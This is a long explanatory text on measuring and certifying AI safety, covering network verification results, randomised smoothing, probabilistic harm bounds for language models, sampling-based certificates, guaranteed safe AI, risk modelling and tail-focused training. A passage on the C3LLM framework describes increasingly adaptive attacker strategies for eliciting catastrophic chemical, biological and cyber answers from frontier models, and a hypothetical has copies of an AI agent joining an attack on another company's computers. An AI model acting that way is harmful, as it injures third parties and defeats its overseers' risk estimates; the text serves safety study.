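Verification of the collision-avoidance networks, which advise pilots how to turn, has become much faster. Early attempts took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem, and found counterexamples to 47 of the properties.

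Many other problems have tiny input sets. For indoor object recognition, for example, they cover camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre or rotations of around 0.00025 degrees. A proof that the network still recognises a chair after such a movement is sound but has little bearing on a robot that drives around a room.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One image classifier in the competition, trained to withstand changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, labelled 83.5% of unaltered test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers on 66.0%. A network with the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labelled 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify its answers on 35.5%.

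A bug in the program that produces a proof can make the proof wrong. One new tool, Agate, gave 955 incorrect or unsupported answers in the main track, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that processes counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is harder to detect. The organisers therefore include some problems with known answers, and in the longer term they want to require proofs that another program can check.

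Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues warn that this rounding may determine whether inputs very close to the boundary of a property pass or fail.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks because it doesn't analyse their internal calculations. The tester adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the most common answer as the output of a new "smoothed" classifier. A small change to the input rarely alters this output, because the noisy copies of the original and altered inputs overlap heavily.

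Suppose the noise added to each value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the original classifier gives the winning answer on a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half. No change shorter than the following radius can alter the vote:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squares of the changes to each value. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33.

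The formula comes from the worst possible classifier with the same p. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p, the one most vulnerable to a change in a particular direction gives that answer on one side of a flat boundary and a different answer on the other. If an attacker moves the input a distance r straight towards the boundary, the probability of the winning answer falls to

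Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This stays above one half as long as r is less than σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 1.16. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, each scaled here from 0 to 1. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over the image alters each value by 0.003, which is less than the gap between adjacent levels on the usual 256-level brightness scale. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or 1.73, so the certificate does not cover it.

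The guarantee is statistical because the tester estimates p from noisy copies and puts a lower confidence bound into the formula. If 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.81σ, or 1.9 in the example. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If the assistant's developer issued one for each of its 10 million daily conversations, as many as 10,000 a day could be wrong on average, and the assistant would have to run a trillion times a day.

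More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it obscures the input, which lowers p. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a product that runs the original network once per input gets no guarantee from it.

Small numerical changes poorly represent the ways conversations differ. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character but makes the dose ten times larger, while a harmless rewording may change every word.

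### Proofs about text

The competition's sentence classifiers are one example of verification applied to text. Researchers took medical queries and questions about whether a chatbot is human, and made variants of each sentence with typos, changed words and paraphrases. An existing language model converted each variant into an embedding, which the benchmark represents as 30 numbers. The input set was the smallest box containing all the variants of one sentence, and the verifier had to prove that a small classifier gave every point in the box the correct label for that sentence.

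α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence maps to, and a new paraphrase may land outside the box. The proofs also cover only a two-layer classifier with about 4,000 parameters. They do not cover the much larger language model that computes the embeddings.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies set propagation to larger text models, with rules for transformers the size of BERT-tiny and GPT-2. It aims to show that findings about a network's internal workings hold for a neighbourhood of inputs as well as a single one. With a conventional input set of radius 0.002, the bounds for two parts of BERT-tiny were too loose to tell the parts apart. A set shaped to fit groups of paraphrases gave bounds that distinguished them.

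Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, argue that existing verification techniques are hard to apply to language models because the number of possible inputs and outputs is enormous, the models choose each token randomly, and some harmful answers are very unlikely. They pursue the more modest goal of proving a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt.

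The possible answers to a prompt form a tree, with a branch for every token the model could write next. If a search finds some harmful answers, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to that prompt. Suppose the search finds three dangerous answers to a question about painkillers, with probabilities of 4 × 10⁻⁸, 3 × 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁸. The probability of a dangerous answer to that question is then at least 8 × 10⁻⁸. This bound needs no confidence level, because it is calculated from the model's probabilities rather than estimated from samples.

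Nazeri and colleagues use the network's internal activity to steer the search towards harmful answers. If this steers the search poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid. They also stop extending an answer once its beginning is harmful, assuming that nothing written later can make it harmless. That assumption could fail for a medical answer that mentions a lethal dose and then warns the user against it.

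A lower bound can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. To prove an upper bound of 10⁻⁷, the search would have to find harmless answers that together make up at least 99.99999% of the probability. If the model had just two equally likely choices at each of 50 positions, there would be about 10¹⁵ answers to check for a single prompt.

### Statistical certificates for language models

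Other researchers certify language models by sampling. The developer writes down a distribution of prompts or conversations, draws independent samples from it, grades the answers and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval, as in the section on counting failures. The certificate states that the failure probability p under that distribution lies between two limits:

P(lower limit ≤ p ≤ upper limit) ≥ 1 − δ

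Here δ is the accepted chance of error. *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language for writing such distributions. One example concerns counterfactual bias, where a model's answers become biased when prompts differ only in the group of people they mention. Another defines a distribution over whole conversations.

A framework called C3LLM, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, applies this approach to catastrophic misuse. Its developers describe it in *How catastrophic is your LLM?*. They represent possible conversations as a graph, in which each node is a prompt and each edge connects prompts with related meanings. They then draw conversations in three ways, which stand for increasingly capable attackers:

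- The simplest attacker picks prompts independently of each other.
- A more capable one follows a path of related prompts through the graph.
- The most capable one adapts, choosing each step in light of the conversation so far and the distance to a harmful target question.

A grader based on ChatGPT decides whether the answers are catastrophic. The tests covered models that were at the frontier at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4, Nova Premier, Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1, in conversations about chemical and biological weapons and cybercrime. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier had lower risks than the others, and Nova Premier's built-in guardrails often blocked unsafe content. For DeepSeek-R1, the certified lower limit on the risk was above 70% in one of the cybercrime distributions.

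At the stated confidence, more than 70% of conversations drawn from that distribution would produce an answer that the grader labels catastrophic. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek-R1 is easy to misuse for cybercrime. It does not show how often ordinary users receive such answers, because the developers chose the prompts in the graph to elicit harm.

Certifying a very low probability this way is as expensive as in any other count.

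The certificate also bounds the probability of failure, not the worst case. Suppose a distribution contains 10,000 equally likely prompts, and the model always fails on one of them and never on the others. The failure probability is 10⁻⁴, so a certificate with an upper limit of 10⁻³ would be correct, even though an attacker who knows the bad prompt can make the model fail every time.

A safety guarantee for a single turn weakens over a long conversation. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) points out that if each turn is safe with probability at least p, the simplest lower bound on the probability that all k turns are safe is pᵏ. At 99% per turn, this bound falls to 82% after 20 turns and 37% after 100. The paper derives a tighter bound by grouping similar conversation states and tracking how the safety margin changes from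 turn to turn. In tests on six language models, observed safety was higher than the certified bounds, as expected if the bounds are valid.

### The guaranteed safe AI programme

A more ambitious proposal would extend proofs from the outputs of a network to their effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one that has a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components:

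- A world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves and how the system's actions affect it.
- A safety specification states the property that the system must satisfy.
- A verifier provides a proof, a bound on a probability or a comparable assurance that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The world model should include every possible future effect that matters to the specification. Where effects are uncertain, it should include too many possible outcomes rather than too few, much as interval propagation allows values that the network can never produce. The necessary level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the system, so Dalrymple and colleagues do not require a complete model of the world.

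Small control problems in the verification competition already follow this pattern. In one set, a single network combines a controller, the physics of the system it controls and a safety certificate. The verifier must check whether the system stays safe from every state the certificate covers. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems, with six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems have only two to six state variables.

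Another set concerns a small network that controls a drone. The property to be proved is that an energy-like quantity keeps falling, so that the drone settles into a stable position. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 of them. The world model is also a neural network, trained to approximate the drone's physics, so the proofs apply to that approximation and not to a real drone.

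### Objections to guaranteed safe AI

Critics of the programme first object that nobody can specify harm precisely enough. A verifier needs a specification that a computer can check, such as "the drone stays within these limits". A computer cannot check "the user comes to no harm", and people may never agree on a formal version of it.

Their second objection is that physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of symbolic rules from which a program could derive what an AI system's actions will lead to. Even with such rules, a proof about a particular person or place would need accurate data about the present state of that person or place, which nobody can collect in enough detail.

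In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds makes this argument about biology. He compares the knowledge such proofs would require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and notes that scientists do not know what much of human RNA does. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also doubts that developers who build only verified tools could compete with those who build generally capable AI.

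Defenders of the programme accept many of these limitations, but they expect AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. They also expect attackers to become so capable that weaker forms of assurance will no longer be enough. Engineers can also design systems to be easier to verify, as chip designers do when they divide a circuit into parts and prove each part correct.

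The competition offers some support for the first of these expectations. Two researchers created the verifier Vibecheck in two months with the programming assistant Claude Code, and it came second, with 3,108 problems solved and no incorrect answers in the main track. But making proofs easier to produce does not answer the objections about specifications and world models, because any mistakes in a proof's assumptions would remain.

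The effect of such a mistake on the guarantee can be large. Suppose a verifier proves that the assistant causes an injury with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷ per conversation if the world model is right, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then

P(injury) ≤ 10⁻⁷ + 0.01

This is about 1%, or 100,000 times the proved bound. The true risk may be far lower, but the proof cannot show that. To support a bound near 10⁻⁷, the developer would need almost complete confidence in the world model, and that confidence has to come from experiments and experience.

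World models are still at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes a vision for the next generation of agents, built on world models that a program can both learn and formally analyse. It cites early results, including world models with measurable errors and methods that guarantee safe improvements in an agent's behaviour. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviews 163 works and concludes that a world model that predicts accurately can still be unsafe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions. These works suggest that by 2026 the approach was usable for systems with a handful of state variables but still a research goal for systems as open-ended as a chat assistant.

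### From a proved property to the absence of harm

A developer could still prove a narrower but useful property of the assistant, for example that no answer states a dose above the maximum listed for that drug in a vetted database. Ordinary software can enforce this rule by checking each answer before the user sees it, and engineers know how to verify ordinary software.

A user could be harmed even if the property always holds. The maximum dose may be too high for someone with kidney disease, or the drug may be dangerous when combined with another that the user never mentioned. An answer such as "take your usual tablets twice as often" states no dose. The database may contain an error, and the software that extracts the drug and dose from the answer may misread an unusual spelling.

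The developer can strengthen the property to cover some of these cases, but each extension requires more information about the world. The system needs an accurate list of the user's medicines to rule out dangerous combinations, and a record of what the user has already taken to rule out an overdose across several conversations. Eventually the proof depends on facts about people that the developer can neither observe nor formalise.

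The proof removes every failure that the rule covers, whatever prompts users send. How far the assistant's failure rate falls depends on what share of its dangerous answers break the rule. The developer has to estimate that share from real use, because it can't be derived from any proof about the rule.

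## From a failure to its harm: loss records, risk models and expert judgement

A dangerous answer from the assistant causes harm only if it reaches someone who acts on it. To estimate injuries or financial losses from the rate of dangerous answers, an analyst needs a probability for each step between the answer and the harm, and few of those steps have good records. Nuclear engineers developed many of the tools for this problem, and several research groups adapted them to AI in 2025.

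### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later step that has more than one possible outcome. Suppose an AI assistant gives one dangerous answer a day. A filter misses the answer with probability 0.1, a user who receives it acts on it with probability 0.2, and a user who acts on it is seriously injured with probability 0.05.

| What happens to the answer | Probability | Times a year |
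|---|---|---|
| The filter stops it | 0.9 | 329 |
| The user receives it but does not act on it | 0.08 | 29 |
| The user acts on it without serious injury | 0.019 | 6.9 |
| The user acts on it and suffers a serious injury | 0.001 | 0.37 |

The first section's estimate of about two injuries a year was based on the assumption that one in twenty of all users who received a dangerous answer came to harm, whereas the figure here is one in a hundred.

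The result of this multiplication is only as reliable as its inputs. If the filter's miss rate could be between 0.02 and 0.5, the estimate ranges from 0.07 to 1.8 injuries a year. An analyst who considers 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5 equally likely should expect 0.75 injuries a year, twice the figure for the middle value, because the highest rate raises the average far more than the lowest lowers it.

Uncertainty also builds up along the chain. If each of the three probabilities were off by a factor of five in the same direction, the result would be off by a factor of 125. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical combined error would be a factor of about 16.

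A fault tree goes in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from the injury and works back through its causes, joining them with AND where all are necessary and OR where any one is enough. A dangerous answer gets past the filter if the filter misjudges it or if the filter is not running. With probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02, and assuming independence, the combined probability is

0.08 + 0.02 − 0.08 × 0.02 = 0.098

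or about the 0.1 in the event tree. Someone who only followed answers forward through a working filter might never think of the hours when it is switched off. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, recommend working in both directions for this reason. Forward analysis explores what a system's abilities could lead to, and backward analysis starts from known harms and can reveal routes that the forward analysis missed.

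### Bayesian networks

The probabilities in the event tree are conditional, so the 0.2 must be the share of users who act on dangerous answers that got past the filter. This may differ from the share who would act on dangerous answers in general.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of events and their causes that gives each event a probability for every combination of its causes. It can include a cause that affects several steps at once. Suppose a tenth of the dangerous answers are subtle, meaning they look like ordinary good advice, and the rest are obvious.

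| | Subtle answers | Obvious answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses the answer | 55% | 5% | 10% |
| User would act on the answer | 65% | 15% | 20% |

The averages are the same as before. But more than half of the answers that get past the filter are now subtle, and users act on 42.5% of the answers they receive. The expected number of serious injuries is 0.78 a year instead of 0.37.

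The network can also be used to reason from effect to cause. Only 10% of dangerous answers are subtle, but after a serious injury, the probability that the answer was subtle is 84%. A developer who wants fewer injuries should therefore first improve how well the filter catches subtle answers, even if that barely changes the filter's overall miss rate.

### The total loss in a year

A company or its insurer usually wants to know the total loss over a year. Both the number of harmful events and the cost of each are random, so the total is

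S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

where N is the number of events and each X is the cost of one. If costs are independent of each other and of N, the average total is the average number of events times the average cost. The rest of the distribution usually requires simulation:

1. Draw the number of costly events for one year, typically from a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that happen at a steady average rate.
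2. Draw a cost for each event.
3. Add the costs.
4. Repeat for many simulated years, then read off the mean and the percentiles.

In the first section's example, 0.9% of dangerous answers cost $10,000 and 0.1% cost $10 million. The 0.1% matches the share that now ends in serious injury. With 365 dangerous answers a year, the assistant causes an average of 3.3 small losses and 0.37 large ones.

| Total loss in a year | Amount |
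|---|---|
| Median | $40,000 |
| Mean | $3.7 million |
| 99% VaR | about $20 million |
| 99% CVaR | about $27 million |

About 69% of years contain no large loss. A company that looked back on three such years could easily conclude that the assistant costs it around $40,000 a year, which is about a ninetieth of the true mean.

The analyst includes the uncertainty about the filter by drawing one miss rate for each whole simulated year. With the three equally likely rates, the mean rises to $7.6 million. Drawing a new rate for each answer would be a mistake because high and low rates would average out within the year, while a filter that is worse than expected stays that way.

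### When the expected loss does not exist

The example assumes that no loss exceeds $10 million. Suppose instead that losses start at $10,000 and have a power-law tail, the case of the generalised Pareto distribution with a positive shape ξ:

P(loss > x) = (10,000 / x)^(1/ξ)

The mean loss is $10,000 plus the area under this curve. At ξ = 1, each tenfold range of losses, such as $10,000 to $100,000 or $100,000 to $1 million, adds about $23,000 to the mean. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the mean is infinite. For any ξ below 1, each range adds less than the one before, and the mean is finite.

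A cap on the loss makes the mean finite again, but the mean may then depend heavily on the cap.

| Shape ξ | Mean loss, cap of $10 million | Cap of $1 billion | Cap of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | $79,000 | $125,000 | $194,000 |
| 2 | $620,000 | $6.3 million | $200 million |

Real losses have a limit, because a failure can't destroy more than exists. But if the tail of the loss distribution is heavy enough, the expected loss depends mostly on what limit someone chooses. Past records don't reveal this problem, because the average of any finite list of losses is finite, although it tends to rise as the list gets longer.

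Insurers limit their losses by capping what a policy pays. If a policy on the assistant paid at most $5 million per event, the insurer's expected payment would fall from $3.7 million a year to about $1.9 million. The company or the injured users would bear the other $1.8 million. Excluding AI from a policy is equivalent to a cap of zero. Neither measure reduces the harm, so an affordable premium is weak evidence that a product is safe unless the policy covers the large losses.

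### What the records contain

The obvious source for these probabilities is a record of past incidents. *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis* (Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build probabilistic models from news reports about AI. The method extracts the system involved, its purpose, the people at risk and the hazards from each report, such as one about a poorly trained recruitment program that rejected candidates. It then represents the links between these as probabilities, so a user could look up how often a kind of system appears with a given hazard.

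These frequencies are shares of news stories. If 30 of 300 stories concern bad medical advice, converting that 10% into a rate per conversation would require knowing the number of conversations and the share of failures that journalists hear about.

News coverage also distorts severity. Suppose bad advice causes 10 deaths and 10,000 minor injuries, and reporters cover half the deaths but only one in a thousand minor injuries. The collection then contains five deaths and ten minor injuries, so deaths make up a third of recorded cases but only about a thousandth of all cases. Incident reports are much better for finding scenarios an analyst had not thought of than for estimating how likely they are.

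Even long-established kinds of loss have poor records. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, needed the average ransom that companies pay after a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) compares the published figures. Across companies of all sizes, one security firm's average was $2.73 million for 2024 and another's was about $550,000 for early 2025. Two sources put the share of victims who pay at about 30%, while a survey by the security firm Sophos put it at 56%, possibly because it asked about each company's worst attack. Victims often hide attacks to protect their reputation, and attackers publish little about the ones that fail.

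If no records exist, analysts can borrow them. The designers of the first nuclear power plants, as Paté-Cornell recounts, used experience with similar parts in the reactors of US Navy submarines. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes the same approach for AI. An analyst who wants to know how an AI-driven warehouse robot will fail starts from the failure records of conventional warehouse robots and adds a small probability ε of a much worse failure:

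F(t) = (1 − ε) × F_borrowed(t) + ε × F_extreme(t)

Here F(t) is the probability that the outcome, such as a cost or a delay, is at most t. The analyst refits the curve as data on the AI system come in.

For the assistant, records of dispensing errors in pharmacies might serve as the borrowed part, which covers everyday failures. The extreme part has no such source, and Perrier leaves ε and the shape of the tail, ξ, to expert judgement. The generalised Pareto distribution has a mean of σ/(1 − ξ). If σ is $1 million, the mean extreme loss is $2 million for ξ = 0.5 and $10 million for ξ = 0.9. Few experts could say which value is right, so estimates of the largest losses still depend on a guess.

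### Many copies with one flaw

The simulation above treats harmful events as independent. That is often reasonable for mistakes by different people, since one pharmacist's slip does not make another's more likely. But copies of an AI model share the same weights, so an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a copy of the same medical assistant, and each copy has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a year. If the copies fail independently, an average of ten fail each year, and more than 25 fail less than once in 50,000 years. Now suppose half of each copy's risk comes from a shared flaw that has a 0.5% chance each year of making every copy fail. The average is still ten failures a year, but all 1,000 copies fail in about one year in 200. An insurer that had set aside only enough money for 25 claims would then be ruined.

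Records of single failures would not show the difference, because each hospital has the same 1% risk in both cases. Paté-Cornell warns that analyses that leave out such dependencies can greatly understate the chance of failure. Her examples include earthquakes and floods, which strike every component of a system at once. A faulty update could do the same to an AI product, and filters and other safeguards that share a weakness could fail together.

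Copies that can communicate may also influence each other. Suppose a developer runs 1,200 copies of an agent and estimates that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of joining an attack on another company's computers. If the copies acted independently, about one would be expected to join, and 700 would be practically impossible. If 700 did join, the developer would know that multiplying a small risk per agent by the number of agents had been the wrong model, but could not tell from the count alone whether the copies shared a flaw, reacted to the same situation or influenced each other.

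For quantities such as costs and delays, Perrier represents dependence with a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a single joint one. The choice of copula matters most for extreme losses. Suppose two hospitals each have a one-in-100 chance of an extreme loss in a given year. Both will suffer one in the same year on average once in 10,000 years if the losses are independent, and once in 100 years if they always occur together. The widely used Gaussian copula makes very extreme losses almost independent even when ordinary losses are strongly correlated, so it is a poor choice for copies of an AI product that share a flaw.

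### SaferAI's cyber models

Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyber attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by states, to estimate how much AI adds to the damage. The models concern deliberate misuse, unlike the assistant's accidental errors, but they use the same kind of arithmetic. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses by criminals without AI, the estimate is

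10 groups × 200 attacks a year each × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 0.064 is the probability that an attack succeeds. The researchers calculated it by dividing an attack into steps, such as breaking in, gaining wider access and copying files, and multiplying the steps' chances of success. The $0.8 million consists of $650,000 in recovery costs and an average ransom payment of $165,000, which takes into account the many victims who pay nothing.

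As a check, they extended their ransom figure to all the criminals in this business and got about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for ransom payments worldwide in 2024. The agreement is encouraging, but the check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the estimated damage.

Nobody has measured how these numbers change when attackers use AI, so the researchers asked experts. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed. The experts estimated each factor assuming that attackers had an AI system able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty on one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their reasons in a workshop and revised their answers. With ten factors and five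 levels of difficulty, one scenario required 50 estimates from each expert.

The researchers turned each answer into a probability distribution and ran a simulation. Each run took all its values from a single expert, because an expert who is pessimistic about one factor may be pessimistic about the others. Mixing experts within a run would have ignored this correlation and made the results look more certain.

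Human experts covered only the ransomware scenario for small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, and they also had it repeat the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted larger increases in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

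The table gives the simulated experts' results for that scenario, as damage per year.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200. It describes uncertainty about the average annual damage, not how much damage varies from year to year, so $1.75 billion is not the loss in the worst year out of twenty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that damage per attack probably has a fat tail, which experts find hard to account for when they estimate an average. They suggest modelling the tail separately.

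The best AI of late 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios, but the estimate fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The researchers attribute the fall partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly to the narrow, symmetrical ranges that Claude gave. At least part of the apparent fall is an artefact, because replacing a range that has a long upper tail with a narrow one lowers the average even when the best guess stays the same.

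Some of the human experts' answers were odd too. One expert estimated that a factor with AI would be a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The models also don't account for defenders responding to better attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, and offer them so that critics can identify which estimate they disagree with.

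### Covering more risks in less detail

A detailed model of one kind of attack doesn't cover other harms. Wisakanto and colleagues gave up some precision to cover a wider range. Their assessors work through a list of an AI system's capabilities, its areas of knowledge, its connections to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they imagine it at its highest plausible level, with everything else held fixed, and consider what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from the system's mistakes and also from things it does successfully, such as persuading people of falsehoods.

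The assessors then assign each scenario a likelihood band and a severity band, each spanning about a factor of ten, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

Wide bands make sense when data are poor, but they do not remove the uncertainty. If the bands were divided at powers of ten, the assistant's central estimate of 0.37 injuries a year would fall in the band from 0.1 to 1. The range of 0.07 to 1.8 spans three bands, so two careful assessors with different views of the filter could report likelihoods two bands apart.

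### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of numerical risk models for AI often point to nuclear power. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which used event trees and fault trees to estimate how often reactors would have serious accidents. Until then, regulators had relied mainly on the argument that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident.

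In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis endorsed the study's method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its accident probabilities. The group could not tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misread the situation. The study had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that regulators had focused on. Its ranking of the dangers was useful even though its probabilities were unreliable. The Commission later adopted numerical benchmarks, including a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation.

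The nuclear precedent supports using scenarios and explicit assumptions for AI, but gives less reason to trust the numbers. Engineers can look up or measure how often a reactor's pumps, valves and pipes fail. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and that retraining can change its behaviour. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers did not foresee. If the nuclear study greatly understated its uncertainty even with data on components, a risk model for AI built largely on opinion probably has ranges that are too narrow as well.

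### Asking experts for the total

Some critics doubt that detailed models improve on asking experts directly how much damage they expect. They think the largest effects come from changes in behaviour, which are missed when a model multiplies separate factors. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will attack, and if losses rise, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. For example, if AI doubles the success rate of ransomware and the extra profit doubles the number of criminal groups, the damage quadruples, but a model that treats the factors separately may show only a doubling. An expert who estimates the total can allow for such effects.

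The critics also distrust the agreement that comes from asking experts narrow questions. If experts agree on every input but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure of the model. A report that uses only their inputs hides that disagreement, because the modellers chose the structure.

The modellers reply that experts find narrow questions easier, and that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. They cite older research on expert judgement that found breaking a question into parts gave better estimates. A detailed model also shows where the risk comes from, which helps defenders decide what to fix. But they concede that combining the parts may undo the benefit of asking narrow questions, and they have not compared the two methods or checked their models against real incidents.

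Paté-Cornell's advice on experts partly supports the modellers. She holds that experts are most useful on the parts of a problem they have experience with, and that some are unaware of the limits of their knowledge. A specialist may have seen hundreds of break-ins but has never seen a year in which every criminal had advanced AI. This favours narrow questions about the individual steps, though such questions don't cover how attackers and defenders react to each other. Asking experts for an overall estimate as well would take little extra effort, and a large gap between that estimate and the one built from the individual steps would suggest that the model leaves out something important.

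### Risk thresholds and safety cases

A risk threshold is a level of risk that a regulator or company has decided not to exceed. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* sketches a possible system in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models and a regulator compares the results with thresholds set in advance.

A limit has to specify which estimate it applies to. Suppose the limit for the assistant is one serious injury a year. The central estimate of 0.37 is below the limit, but the upper estimate of 1.8 is above it. If the three miss rates are equally likely, the average of 0.75 is also below the limit, although there is a one-in-three chance that the true rate is above it. The assistant would fail a stricter rule that required 95% confidence that the rate is below one.

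The event tree shows that measuring the filter's miss rate would narrow the estimate, so the developer could test the filter on 1,000 dangerous answers. If it missed 100, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate would be about 8% to 12%. The estimate would then be between 0.30 and 0.43 injuries a year, provided that the test answers resembled real ones and the other two probabilities were right.

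A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that risk models should supply evidence for safety cases, and that safety cases cannot replace risk models. A safety case for the assistant can focus on the dangers it names, whereas a risk model is supposed to cover the full range of ways harm could arise.

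The same paper compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against events that society considers unacceptable. AI developers can rarely give such guarantees for a large model, but sometimes can for simpler software around it, like the maximum-dose check in the previous section.

Murray and colleagues describe the typical framework of commitments that AI companies had published by 2025 as a set of if-then rules, under which a company applies certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous capability. OpenAI, for example, set one threshold at a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. That threshold doesn't specify a probability of attack or a number of casualties. The European Union's code of practice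 for general-purpose AI goes further and calls on signatories to model systemic risks.

A company can apply an if-then rule by testing a capability before release, without estimating how criminals or users will behave. But such rules don't measure how much the safeguards reduce the risk. For the assistant, a rule might require a filter as soon as tests showed that the model could recommend a lethal dose. A filter that missed 2% of dangerous answers and one that missed 50% would both satisfy this rule, although the second would allow 25 times as many injuries.

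## Training a model to fail less in the tail

Further training can lower a risk. Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to lower a loss, a number that is high when an answer is bad. Ordinary training lowers the average loss, which rare failures barely affect. If a dangerous answer has a loss of 100, an ordinary one has a loss of 1, and the assistant gives dangerous answers at a rate of 10⁻⁷, those answers add 0.001% to the average.

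### Four objectives

Let L be the loss on a prompt drawn from the input distribution, S a set of prompts, and p̂ an estimate of the failure probability. The table shows the quantity that training lowers under each of four objectives.

| Objective | Quantity to lower |
|---|---|
| Average loss | E[L] |
| Worst loss (adversarial training) | the maximum of L over all prompts in S |
| CVaR at level α | the average of L over the worst fraction 1 − α of cases |
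| Average loss with a penalty | E[L] + λp̂ |

The constant λ sets how much average performance the developer would give up for a lower estimated failure probability.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two models and tests both on 100 equally likely prompts. An answer with a loss of 50 or more counts as dangerous.

| Prompts | Loss of model A | Loss of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary | 1 | 2 |
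| 9 awkward | 10 | 30 |
| 1 rare | 100 | 40 |

Model A is better on 99 of the prompts and dangerous on the last. The objectives split evenly between the two models.

| Objective | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.8 | 4.9 | A |
| Worst loss | 100 | 40 | B |
| 90% CVaR | 19 | 31 | A |
| Average + 1,000 × failure probability | 12.8 | 4.9 | B |

The settings matter as much as the choice of objective. The 99% CVaR favours B because it covers only the single worst prompt. The penalised average favours A if λ is below 210, or if the estimator misses the rare prompt and estimates A's failure probability as zero.

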